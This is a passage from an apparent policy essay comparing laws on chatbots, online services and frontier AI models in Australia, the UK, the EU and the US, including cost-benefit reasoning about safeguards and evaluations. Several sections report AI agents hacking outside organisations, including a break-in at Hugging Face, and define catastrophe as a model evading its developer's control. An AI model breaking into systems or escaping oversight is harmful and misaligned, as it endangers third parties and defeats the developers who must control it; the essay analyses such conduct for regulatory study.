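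Regulation was not the only reason nuclear construction stalled. Costs were already rising in the 1970s, and orders for new reactors had slowed before Three Mile Island. An accident can also destroy demand even if regulators do nothing. But it is hard to argue that the rules had no effect, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now loosening them. In March 2026 it announced a more flexible licensing route meant to be faster and cheaper. In July it proposed removing the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the fixed dose limits. The NRC's chairman complains in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) that designers of new reactors are "trying to hit a moving target" because nobody can say how much shielding is reasonable. The final version is due in February 2027, according to the Nuclear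 Innovation Alliance (2026).

Longstreth and colleagues also want to make licensing cheaper and faster, but warn that sweeping changes could reduce efficiency and damage public confidence in nuclear safety. A narrower lesson for AI legislators is that an open-ended duty to keep reducing risk becomes expensive when developers can't tell when they have done enough, so the law should name an acceptable method or a stopping point. The objection also applies much more strongly to licensing every AI system than to testing the few that could contribute to a catastrophe. Even for those, a regulator should estimate both the benefits lost through delay and the harms delay might prevent.

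### Software with no single use

A drug company seeks approval for a particular disease, and an aircraft is built to fly, but developers of general-purpose AI can't list everything people will do with it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that established safety standards start from a product's intended use, and that most AI standards were written when systems had narrow purposes. Developers should also consider foreseeable misuse, but most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A critic can conclude that no regulator could certify a general-purpose system as safe.

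Older rules seldom certified anything as safe in general. OSHA set one limit for airborne benzene across many industries. Car makers must install brakes and seat belts without knowing where each buyer will drive, and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a disease that its trials never covered. Similarly, an AI rule can address a particular hazard, such as helping someone plan a suicide or completing a simulated attack on a corporate network, whatever the system's other uses.

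Passing tests for known hazards is little evidence that a system is free of hazards nobody has thought to list. A car's possible failures are fairly well known after a century of driving, but users are still discovering what AI systems can do. AI safety therefore has to depend more on monitoring after release than car safety does, and the duty to monitor should last as long as people use the system.

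## Statutory duties of care for chatbots and online services

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Act requires companies that run online services, including AI chatbots, to find and reduce foreseeable risks to Australians before anyone is hurt. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), the bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43. The opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

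The Australian Government published a full draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), in September. Under it, the duty begins 12 months after royal assent. Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, also reports that the Act takes effect in a year, so companies probably have until about the end of 2027 to prepare. The Act differs from the draft in places because the House made 23 amendments and the Senate made more, but the draft is still the best guide to how the government meant the duty to work.

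### What is reasonably practicable

Section 26 of the draft requires anyone responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 25H sets out what a company has to weigh up in deciding what that means:

1. How likely the harm is.
2. How severe it might be.
3. What the company knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of reducing it.
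4. Which of those ways are available and suitable.
5. After all that, what they would cost and how they would affect privacy, including whether either is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Section 18 of Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 contains the same list in almost the same words, but doesn't mention privacy. Cost comes last in both lists, so a company can't set a safety budget first and then look for risks that fit it.

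The third item makes it harder for a developer to benefit from ignorance. Transluce, working outside the companies, found that older models reinforced delusions in most of its simulated conversations. A developer that had never run such a test could hardly claim that it had no way to find out whether its own models did the same.

The draft gives no figure for gross disproportion. Applying the test in one country also raises a problem that a factory owner doesn't face. Suppose 10 million of the 100 million users in the running example are Australian. The $50 million safeguard would prevent five deaths a year worldwide but only half a death a year in Australia, worth $7.1 million at the American value of a life. If a court compared the whole cost with the Australian benefit, the ratio would be about 7, and the developer could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate. If the court counted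 only Australia's tenth of the cost, the ratio would be 0.7 and the safeguard would be compulsory. Under the first method, every country could excuse the developer from a safeguard that is worth its cost worldwide. The second method is fairer because the developer pays for the software once and uses it everywhere.

The final wording may be looser. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) describes the finished law as requiring services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". A court would still need a way to decide what is appropriate, and the workplace test is the obvious one to use.

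### The yearly risk assessment

Section 26A of the draft requires a company to complete a written risk assessment at least once a year and before any change to its service that could create new risks. The company must identify all reasonably foreseeable risks, the people they may affect, and the content, design features or other systems that cause them. It must then assess how likely and how severe each risk is, describe its safeguards, and record how well it expects them to work and why. It must keep the assessment for six years and give it to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, within 30 days of a request.

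A company that skips the assessment breaches its duty of care, even if its service has harmed nobody. It owes that duty to "persons in Australia", whether or not it knows who they are. This settles the dispute over premise 4 in law for the harms the Act covers.

Premise 2 requires an estimate that is sound enough to act on. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis cites an independent review of the old law for "significant and emerging harms" and strong community expectations, but it doesn't give the number of people harmed or the number the new duty would protect. Australia ordered companies to produce a population-level estimate rather than basing its duty on one. This is defensible, because the companies hold the data and an assessment costs far less than most safeguards.

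The usefulness of these assessments will depend on how companies measure likelihood. If each of 10 million Australian users has a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of dying because of a chatbot, the chance of at least one death in Australia is about 63 per cent a year, but a company could cite the individual risk and call the likelihood of death negligible. The draft refers to the risk of harm "posed by the service in Australia", which favours the national figure. A regulator should still ask for both, since users need the individual risk to judge how worried to be, and the company needs the national risk to decide how much it should spend on safeguards.

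Companies could also choose assumptions that make their products look safe. The draft would let the Commissioner prescribe "standards, benchmarks or other metrics", and the Commissioner could use this power to require the error rates and yearly counts that OpenAI left out of its figures on users in crisis. The draft also provides for a scheme to give approved researchers access to data.

### Fines and the right to sue

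The September draft set the maximum penalty for a breach at 60,000 penalty units, which ABC News gives as A$109 million (US$72 million). The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and the Greens obtained a maximum of 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. This raises the maximum only for companies with more than A$2.18 billion in revenue. A company with A$100 billion in revenue could be fined up to A$5 billion. A fixed maximum would have deterred the largest companies least, and their products reach the most people.

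The Greens also obtained an external complaints body and a right for individuals and groups to sue. The Act therefore departs from Woods and Perrin's original proposal, under which only the regulator could enforce the duty. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, as saying that regulators' fines "may not always be enough to drive meaningful change" at the largest companies. A recent American settlement supports her view. According to Information Age, Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion, 250 times the maximum fine in the Australian draft, to settle claims by several states that it had targeted young users with features designed to keep them engaged.

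A right to sue does little for people whose injuries can be detected only in population statistics. The Act can help a claimant establish a duty and a breach, but to get compensation they will presumably still have to prove that the breach caused their injury. Group actions would let many families share the expense of proving a breach, but they would still have to prove who was affected by it.

The right to sue could also make the yearly assessments worse. An assessment that records a serious risk and an unused safeguard would be excellent evidence for a claimant, so a company's lawyers will want it to be bland. Parliament could have reduced this temptation by making a poor assessment legally riskier than a frank one. The Commissioner could still do so by treating it as a serious breach when a company omits a risk that outsiders can easily find.

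### Which chatbot harms the Act covers

The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued in September that a broad duty can replace many specific rules and adapt to new circumstances, but that the draft's definition of a "safe online environment" narrowed the duty markedly. For adults, the draft covers only "seriously harmful material and conduct", defined by a list that includes material encouraging or instructing people to take their own lives. It would therefore cover a chatbot that helped someone plan a suicide. The draft also recognises harm from conduct "whether or not engaged in" by a user, so it would matter little that the encouragement came from software.

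Other harms to adults are not on the list. A chatbot that spent months confirming a man's belief that he was being followed, without encouraging violence or self-harm, would probably comply with the duty. So would one that made its users slightly lonelier, although the causal evidence is best for loneliness. Workplace law covers health and safety in general, not just listed harms.

For children, the draft also covers pornography, bullying, encouragement of disordered eating, anything else that could seriously harm a child, and any harm that comes from a service's design features. It names features typical of social media, such as endless feeds and follower counts, but not the features that matter most in chatbots, such as flattery, memory of past conversations and romantic characters. However, its definition of a design feature is open-ended, so the Commissioner could argue that these count.

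According to Stan, the Act will also bar AI chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children. The evidence for this specific rule within a general duty is mostly individual cases like that of Sewell Setzer, since nobody has published a sound estimate of how often such attachments harm children. The rule is still easier to defend than an age-based ban, because a child could go on using the chatbot for homework or advice. It could be hard to decide what counts as "emotional intimacy". A reply that expresses sympathy about a bad day at school is polite, and one that tells the child the chatbot has missed them is probably over the line, but many replies fall in between.

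### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to assess the risks from illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, from content harmful to them. They must then take proportionate measures. What is proportionate depends on the provider's size and capacity as well as the risk, whereas British workplace law disregards a company's ability to pay. A company that follows the codes of practice from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, counts as having complied. This gives it the stopping point that reactor designers complained of lacking. The Office of Impact Analysis presents the absence of such "safe harbours" as a benefit of the Australian approach. Without them, a company can't use compliance with an outdated code as a defence, but it also can't be sure when it has done enough.

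The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital duty of care* notes that these services must identify, analyse and assess the "systemic risks" linked to them, much as Australia's duty would require. A threshold based on the number of people exposed is simple but can miss the more dangerous service. A service with 40 million users and a one-in-a-million annual risk of death would cause forty deaths a year, four times as many as the running example, but would fall below the threshold.

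| | Australia | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess the risks | Online services in general, except low-risk ones | Services where users share content, and search engines | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users |
| Standard for safeguards | Reasonably practicable (September draft) | Proportionate to the risk and to the provider's size and capacity | Reasonable, proportionate and effective |
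| Maximum fine | A$109 million or 5% of global revenue | £18 million or 10% of global revenue | 6% of global revenue |
| Chatbots covered | Chatbots in general | Those that share content between users, search the web or generate pornography (Ofcom's 2024 reading) | Mainly those that work as search engines or belong to a large platform |

The British and European laws fit chatbots badly because legislators wrote them for services that pass content from one person to another. Under Ofcom's 2024 interpretation, the Online Safety Act may not cover a companion app that talks to one user at a time and doesn't search the web, although families have sued over this kind of product. The UK Government later announced that its Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill would give it new powers to introduce targeted measures quickly. A supporter quoted in the announcement expected these to include action against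 high-risk chatbots, but still wanted a new Online Safety Act. In the EU, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for a very large search engine. It is less clear that the duties on such search engines would cover a private conversation about suicide that involved no search. The EU AI Act separately regulates the models behind chatbots.

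The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that Ofcom found no significant change in British children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties began. Exposure might have risen without the Act, and nine months is a short time to redesign a large platform. But the result is a warning to Australia, whose duty also relies on companies to assess their own risks and choose their own measures, because a company can complete every assessment on time without making anyone safer. Ofcom did measure the outcome, as Woods and Perrin had wanted, and it can tighten the rules in response. Pinsent Masons' *Body stigma and depression content earmarked for stricter UK regulation* describes a proposal to make services control children's access to two further kinds of content more closely.

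### Specific safeguards in California and New York

American legislators have tried several approaches. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, is the best-known law requiring specific safeguards. The operator of a companion chatbot must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

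Individual cases were the main evidence for the bill. Setzer's mother campaigned for it, and its sponsor also cited 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI over his suicide. Legislators could not have used OpenAI's figures on users in crisis, because the company published them two weeks after Newsom signed the bill. For a safeguard that places little burden on companies, such as a crisis referral, individual cases may well be enough evidence, because they can show that a chatbot has responded dangerously and that a better response was available.

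Usage data would have improved the three-hour reminder. If teenagers used companion apps the way they use ChatGPT, more than 98 per cent of them would never see it. The reminder could still help if the harm is concentrated among the heaviest users, but legislators had no evidence that it was, or that reminders work.

From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. This population-wide count will be hard to interpret, because a company could report more referrals if more of its users were in danger, if it had more users, or if its detector had become more sensitive. Legislators could fix this by also requiring operators to report their number of users and their detectors' error rates.

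New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a similar procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. Legislators in both states returned to the subject in 2026, and in October New York adopted another law based on specific safeguards.

Rules like these are easy to check, and a small company can learn what it must do by reading them. But they cover only the dangers legislators had in mind. For example, a law about suicide doesn't require a developer to do anything about delusions, however many users they affect.

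On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they were not "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that it could amount to a total ban for minors. He was probably right, because no amount of testing can show that a chatbot is incapable of a bad reply. If a developer ran 50,000 test conversations without a failure, it could rule out only failure rates above about six in 100,000. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have sixty failures a day. The bill treated any possibility of harm as too much, which is the same mistake OSHA made with benzene.

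### General duties in Congress and Colorado

A general duty leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. The main federal example, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require platforms to take reasonable care when designing features to prevent foreseeable harms to minors, such as depression and compulsive use. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not take it up. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, says the effort has stagnated. The bill was also written for platforms, which is why Nonnecke and others want a separate duty for chatbots.

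Its supporters used both kinds of evidence. Bereaved parents testified and lobbied, and campaigners cited a 2023 advisory from the US Surgeon General, which reported that adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. Unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online, so this relative risk of 2 is weaker support for premise 1 than it looks. It is a much stronger argument for a duty to investigate than for any particular limit on use.

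Colorado went further than Congress and enacted a duty of reasonable care in 2024. The law required developers and users of AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Detecting that discrimination required population-level evidence, because someone who is refused a loan usually can't tell whether the software was biased. A comparison of refusal rates between groups, adjusted for other differences between them, can reveal a pattern.

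The duty was due to begin in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June at a special session in August 2025. Businesses had complained about the cost and said they could not tell what reasonable care required. A general duty is especially open to this second complaint before it takes effect, when there are no cases or official guidance to consult. Australia's year of preparation gives its Commissioner time to issue guidance, though critics can also use that time to organise.

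### Strict liability in New Jersey

New Jersey's bill A5607 relies on strict liability, under which an injured person can bring a claim based on their individual case without showing that the developer was careless. Legislators who choose this design don't need a population-level estimate, because they leave developers to work out which safeguards are worth adopting.

One clear advantage of strict liability over a duty of reasonable care is that it gives a developer a reason to consider whether its product should reach so many people. A developer that has taken every reasonable precaution meets the duty and owes nothing for the harm that remains, but under strict liability it pays for that harm too, and the amount grows with the number of users.

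The disadvantage of strict liability is that a developer pays for the harm its product does but receives no credit for the harm it prevents. Suppose that each year a chatbot earns $30 million, causes three deaths that families can prove, and talks ten other people out of suicide. At $14.2 million per death, the developer would owe $42.6 million a year and would do better to close the service. Seven more people would then die each year. If the chatbot saved nobody, closing it could be the right result. Even with strict liability, legislators still need a population-level estimate to know which of these situations they are in.

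Strict liability still requires proof of causation, so developers could ignore deaths that are visible only in statistics. A general duty enforced by a regulator addresses those deaths better, and specific safeguards work best where a particular reply is plainly dangerous. Australia's Act combines all of these approaches except strict liability, which makes it a stronger design than any single American law but harder to comply with.

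### Vague harms and lawful speech

The most common objection to the Australian Act is that it will suppress lawful speech. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it a "blank check for political censorship", ABC News reports. The US ambassador, David Brat, said that "vaguely defined" harms and penalties of up to 5 per cent of revenue would push platforms to censor. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, complained of "undefined concepts of harm".

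The complaint had more force against the September draft, which allowed the communications minister to add new kinds of harmful material. The Liberal Party of Australia condemned this in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* (2026) as giving the minister too much power. According to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), the government removed this power after a backlash. The government also exempted several kinds of material, including journalism, entertainment, academic research and public health information. Most of the remaining categories, such as death threats and instructions for suicide, are no vaguer than ordinary criminal law. The provision on other material that could seriously harm children is still open-ended. The provision on hostility to women arguably is too, although Stan reports that Parliament tightened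 it.

Even with clear definitions, platforms would still have an incentive to delete too much. Suppose a platform has 1,000 doubtful posts, of which 50 are harmful and 950 are lawful. If each harmful post left online adds A$100 to its expected fines, and each lawful post deleted costs it A$1 in lost advertising, deleting all 1,000 saves A$5,000 and costs A$950. The platform will therefore delete 19 lawful posts for every harmful one. The Office of Impact Analysis acknowledges that services may moderate more strictly than the government intends and proposes guidance to address this, but guidance does little to counter a financial incentive.

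Supporters can reply that the duty concerns a company's systems rather than individual posts, so one mistake should not bring a fine. The EU has a better answer, which is to require the largest platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression along with other risks. Australia's Commissioner could do something similar by requiring companies to estimate how much lawful material their safeguards remove, since these false alarms are as much a population-level effect as the harm the safeguards prevent.

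For chatbots, the greater danger is that users won't get answers, rather than that a politician's speech will be removed. A developer afraid of the Act might make its chatbot refuse any conversation about suicide, which would fail the people who most need to talk. Developers will have a reason to avoid such refusals if the Commissioner treats abandoning a user in crisis as a failure of the duty.

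In the United States the objection can defeat a law, because the First Amendment protects speech from the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code that required companies to write reports on the risk that children would see harmful content, and to plan how to reduce it. The court thought this requirement probably forced companies to express opinions about speech and to act as censors. An American version of Australia's yearly assessment could well be blocked too. A duty limited to what a company's own chatbot says might be more likely to survive. In the Setzer case in 2025, a federal trial judge declined to accept, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was protected speech, though that preliminary view doesn't settle the question.

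### Costs for small companies

A yearly risk assessment costs about the same to write however many people use the service. If it cost $100,000, a service with 100 million users would pay a tenth of a cent per user, and one with 10,000 users would pay $10 per user. Brat made a related complaint on behalf of larger companies, that the law would "impose disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies relative to competitors".

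The government's Office of Impact Analysis puts the combined cost to Australian businesses at an average of A$1.408 million a year over ten years. At the American value of a life, preventing one death every fifteen years would justify that cost. But the estimate leaves out the foreign companies that run most of the large platforms and chatbots. It also omits any harm to users, such as lost privacy or less useful services, so it can't show that the Act as a whole is worthwhile.

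The obvious solution for small companies is to exempt them when the risk is low. Communications Minister Anika Wells gave the websites of cafés and bookkeepers as examples of services the law would not affect, and the draft included a ministerial power to grant exemptions. Exemptions should depend on risk, not size alone. Character.AI was small by revenue but had millions of users, many of them children, so an exemption based on revenue could have covered one of the products that most needed supervision.

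The American laws that specify safeguards are cheaper for small developers to follow because developers don't have to work out for themselves what to do. Australia could get some of the same benefit by publishing a short template assessment for low-risk services and a fuller one for companion apps.

### Privacy

A company can't protect children from a chatbot without some idea of which users are children. Age checks therefore apply to adults too, who may have to show identification or let software estimate their age from their face. Scanning everyone's conversations for signs of danger is even more intrusive.

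The draft dealt with this by treating privacy like cost. A company may take into account a safeguard's effect on the privacy that "an ordinary reasonable person would expect", including whether the effect is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This improves on workplace law, which has no need to consider privacy. But borrowing the phrase "grossly disproportionate" also favours safety over privacy, since it suggests that a loss of privacy somewhat greater than the safety benefit would be acceptable. That is much harder to justify here than in the workplace, because the loss from a developer reading too many conversations falls on the users whom the law is supposed to protect, whereas an employer that pays too much for a guard rail bears the loss of reducing a danger it created.

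A test based on what people expect is also unstable, because a developer can lower its users' expectations of privacy by announcing that it monitors every conversation. Further monitoring then appears less intrusive. The Commissioner could avoid this by asking what people would reasonably expect if companies had made no such announcements.

The draft exempts lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults". This covers two adults who message each other, but probably not an adult who confides in a chatbot, because the chatbot isn't an adult. The difference is reasonable because the developer is responsible for the chatbot's side of the conversation. But that responsibility justifies regulating what the chatbot says more than it justifies monitoring what the user says. A developer can make its model respond better in a crisis without anyone reading the exchange, and a regulator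 should prefer such safeguards where they work as well as monitoring.

### Industry influence on drafting

Companies can also shape a duty to suit themselves. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to report how often their chatbots raised the subject of suicide first. Whoever asked for the change, legislators removed this measure of harmful behavior before passing the bill and kept the count of crisis referrals, which measures something chatbots do right.

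In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been promoting competing ballot measures on children and AI in California, agreed on a joint measure. Critics of such deals fear that a developer will support only rules it already follows, or rules whose fixed costs are hard on smaller rivals. OpenAI, for example, had begun showing break reminders two months before California required companion chatbots to show them.

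Influence of this kind isn't always harmful. Developers know far more than legislators about which safeguards are feasible, and a rule written without their advice may be impossible to follow. The agreement also didn't stop Common Sense Media from publishing its critical test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents in October. A rule that companies helped to write deserves more trust if it requires them to do something new or lets outsiders check what they already claim to do. By that standard, the reporting requirement that California dropped was more valuable than the reminder it kept.

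Australia is a partial counterexample. Its previous system relied on codes that industry helped to write, and the review behind the new law judged that system no longer sufficient. Final negotiations with the Greens made the law stricter. Pressure came instead from the United States, whose diplomats, Smalley reports, objected in September to "rigid, one-size-fits-all platform design requirements", such as making companies offer feeds in date order. The Act nevertheless requires social media platforms to let users switch off algorithmic feeds. Companies will have another chance to influence the outcome while the Commissioner decides what the duty means in practice, a process that gets much less attention than a vote in Parliament. Publishing the evidence each company submits, including any risk estimates, would let other experts find errors before the guidance becomes final.

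## Mandatory evaluations and safeguards for frontier models

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, are meant to prevent catastrophes that have never happened, whereas laws on chatbots and online services mostly respond to harms people have already suffered. The European Union, California and South Korea have frontier-model laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In all four, a developer's duties depend mainly on how much computing power it used to train the model, rather than on an estimate of the risk.

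### Computing power as the trigger

Regulators measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, as Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box*. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. The other three laws set their thresholds at 10^26.

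| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
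| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, plus tests of how advanced the system is and how widely it affects people | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

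A developer can work out how many operations a training run will use before it starts, without running any tests. A threshold of 10^26 operations also exempts most small firms, because a run that size costs about $140 million if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

Computing power is a poor measure of risk. Better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models. Computing power also doesn't reflect who can use a model, which greatly affected Anterola and colleagues' estimates of added cybercrime. It is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which developers must investigate, but not which safeguards they must install.

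### The EU's duty to evaluate

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the main duty. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the evaluations are needed particularly before a model first goes on the market. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes a model's "reach", so the number of people exposed matters in principle, although the law attaches no probability or number of victims to it.

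Most providers demonstrate compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must state what level of systemic risk they will accept and use it to decide whether to proceed with a model. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a risk threshold, but each company chooses its own level.

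The EU's approach is unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that host no frontier developer and found none outside the EU that imposes a binding duty on model developers to carry out evaluations.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order safeguards, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical discussions. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

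In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If that exception covers a model that escapes during testing, the Act would not cover accidents caused by the evaluations it requires.

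The inquiry was still open in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. It also describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to check them. Soares put the AI Office's compliance team at 34 people and its safety team at 38, with a request for 38 more staff pending.

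### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, what thresholds they use and what safeguards they apply, but neither state prescribes a particular evaluation. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

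In the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
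2. It carries out a cyber-attack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule excludes most of the harms that a population-level estimate of chatbot use would reveal. Even a thousand deaths a year would not count if they occurred in separate incidents. The definition also sets no probability threshold, so each developer has to decide whether a one-in-10,000 chance of a thousand deaths is "material", and two developers could reasonably disagree.

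New York developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found similar gaps in California's law, which doesn't require developers to report near misses and has no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to qualify. Risk modellers most need data on near misses because full catastrophes are so rare.

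The penalties are also weak. In New York, a developer that skipped a $50 million safeguard promised in its framework would risk a first fine of at most $1 million. If the framework made no such promise, there might be no violation, which gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development.

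New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The version of the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 barred a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law has no such ban. Her complaint was fair, since nobody had said what probability would be unreasonable, but legislators could have specified one instead of dropping the rule.

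New York can still tighten its requirements, since its new oversight office can issue further rules on reporting. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week later. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor has raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch". A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

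### The US federal arrangement

The federal government has no comparable statute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A second order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

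In practice, the arrangement has been less voluntary than it sounds. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

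The federal government has shown that it can stop a release much faster than any state could. But without a published threshold, developers can't tell what would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't judge whether the estimate behind a decision was sound.

### The value of a test result

In a poorly understood field, it can make sense to require an evaluation before requiring an expensive safeguard. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability that would cause $400 million in expected harm a year. A safeguard would remove the risk but cost the developer $50 million a year. Given the 10 per cent chance, the safeguard would prevent only $40 million in expected harm a year, so it isn't worth requiring unless an evaluation finds the ability.

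Now suppose a perfect test would reveal whether the model has the ability. The developer would install the safeguard only if the test found it, at an expected cost of 10 per cent of $50 million, or $5 million. That is $35 million less than the expected loss without a test. In general, if q is the probability of danger, L the loss if the model is dangerous and C the cost of the safeguard, then

value of a perfect test = min(C, qL) − qC.

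A test that costs $1 million is clearly worthwhile here, even though the same estimate could not justify the safeguard.

Real tests produce errors. If this one missed 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of safe ones, the expected combined cost of harm and safeguards would be $16.5 million, so the test would still save $23.5 million a year. The test result would also improve the estimate for the next model and give legislators a better basis for later rules.

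A test is worthless, however, if no result would change what anyone does. Suppose a model has only a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Of every 1,000 such models, the imperfect test would flag 107, of which 99 would be safe. A flagged model would have a 7.5 per cent chance of being dangerous and an expected loss of $30 million. That is still less than the cost of the safeguard, so the regulator would not require it whatever the test showed. The test would be useful only if a flag led to a better test or a cheaper safeguard.

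An evaluation result can also have no effect because the developer has already decided to release the model. This could happen under the California and New York laws, which require a developer to hold back a dangerous model only if its own framework does. The EU's Code requires companies to decide in advance what they would find unacceptable, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts this with deciding around the time of release. A company could still set a level it never expects to reach.

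Supporters of testing can reply that a worrying result might affect decisions other than release. It might lead a developer to protect the model better against theft, limit who can use it, or warn the people who would have to deal with an attack. Even an inconclusive result can matter, since Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its tests had failed to rule out danger. But supporters could use this reply to defend any test. Before making a test compulsory, a regulator should have to name the decision it might change and the result that would change it.

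### What a clean test record proves

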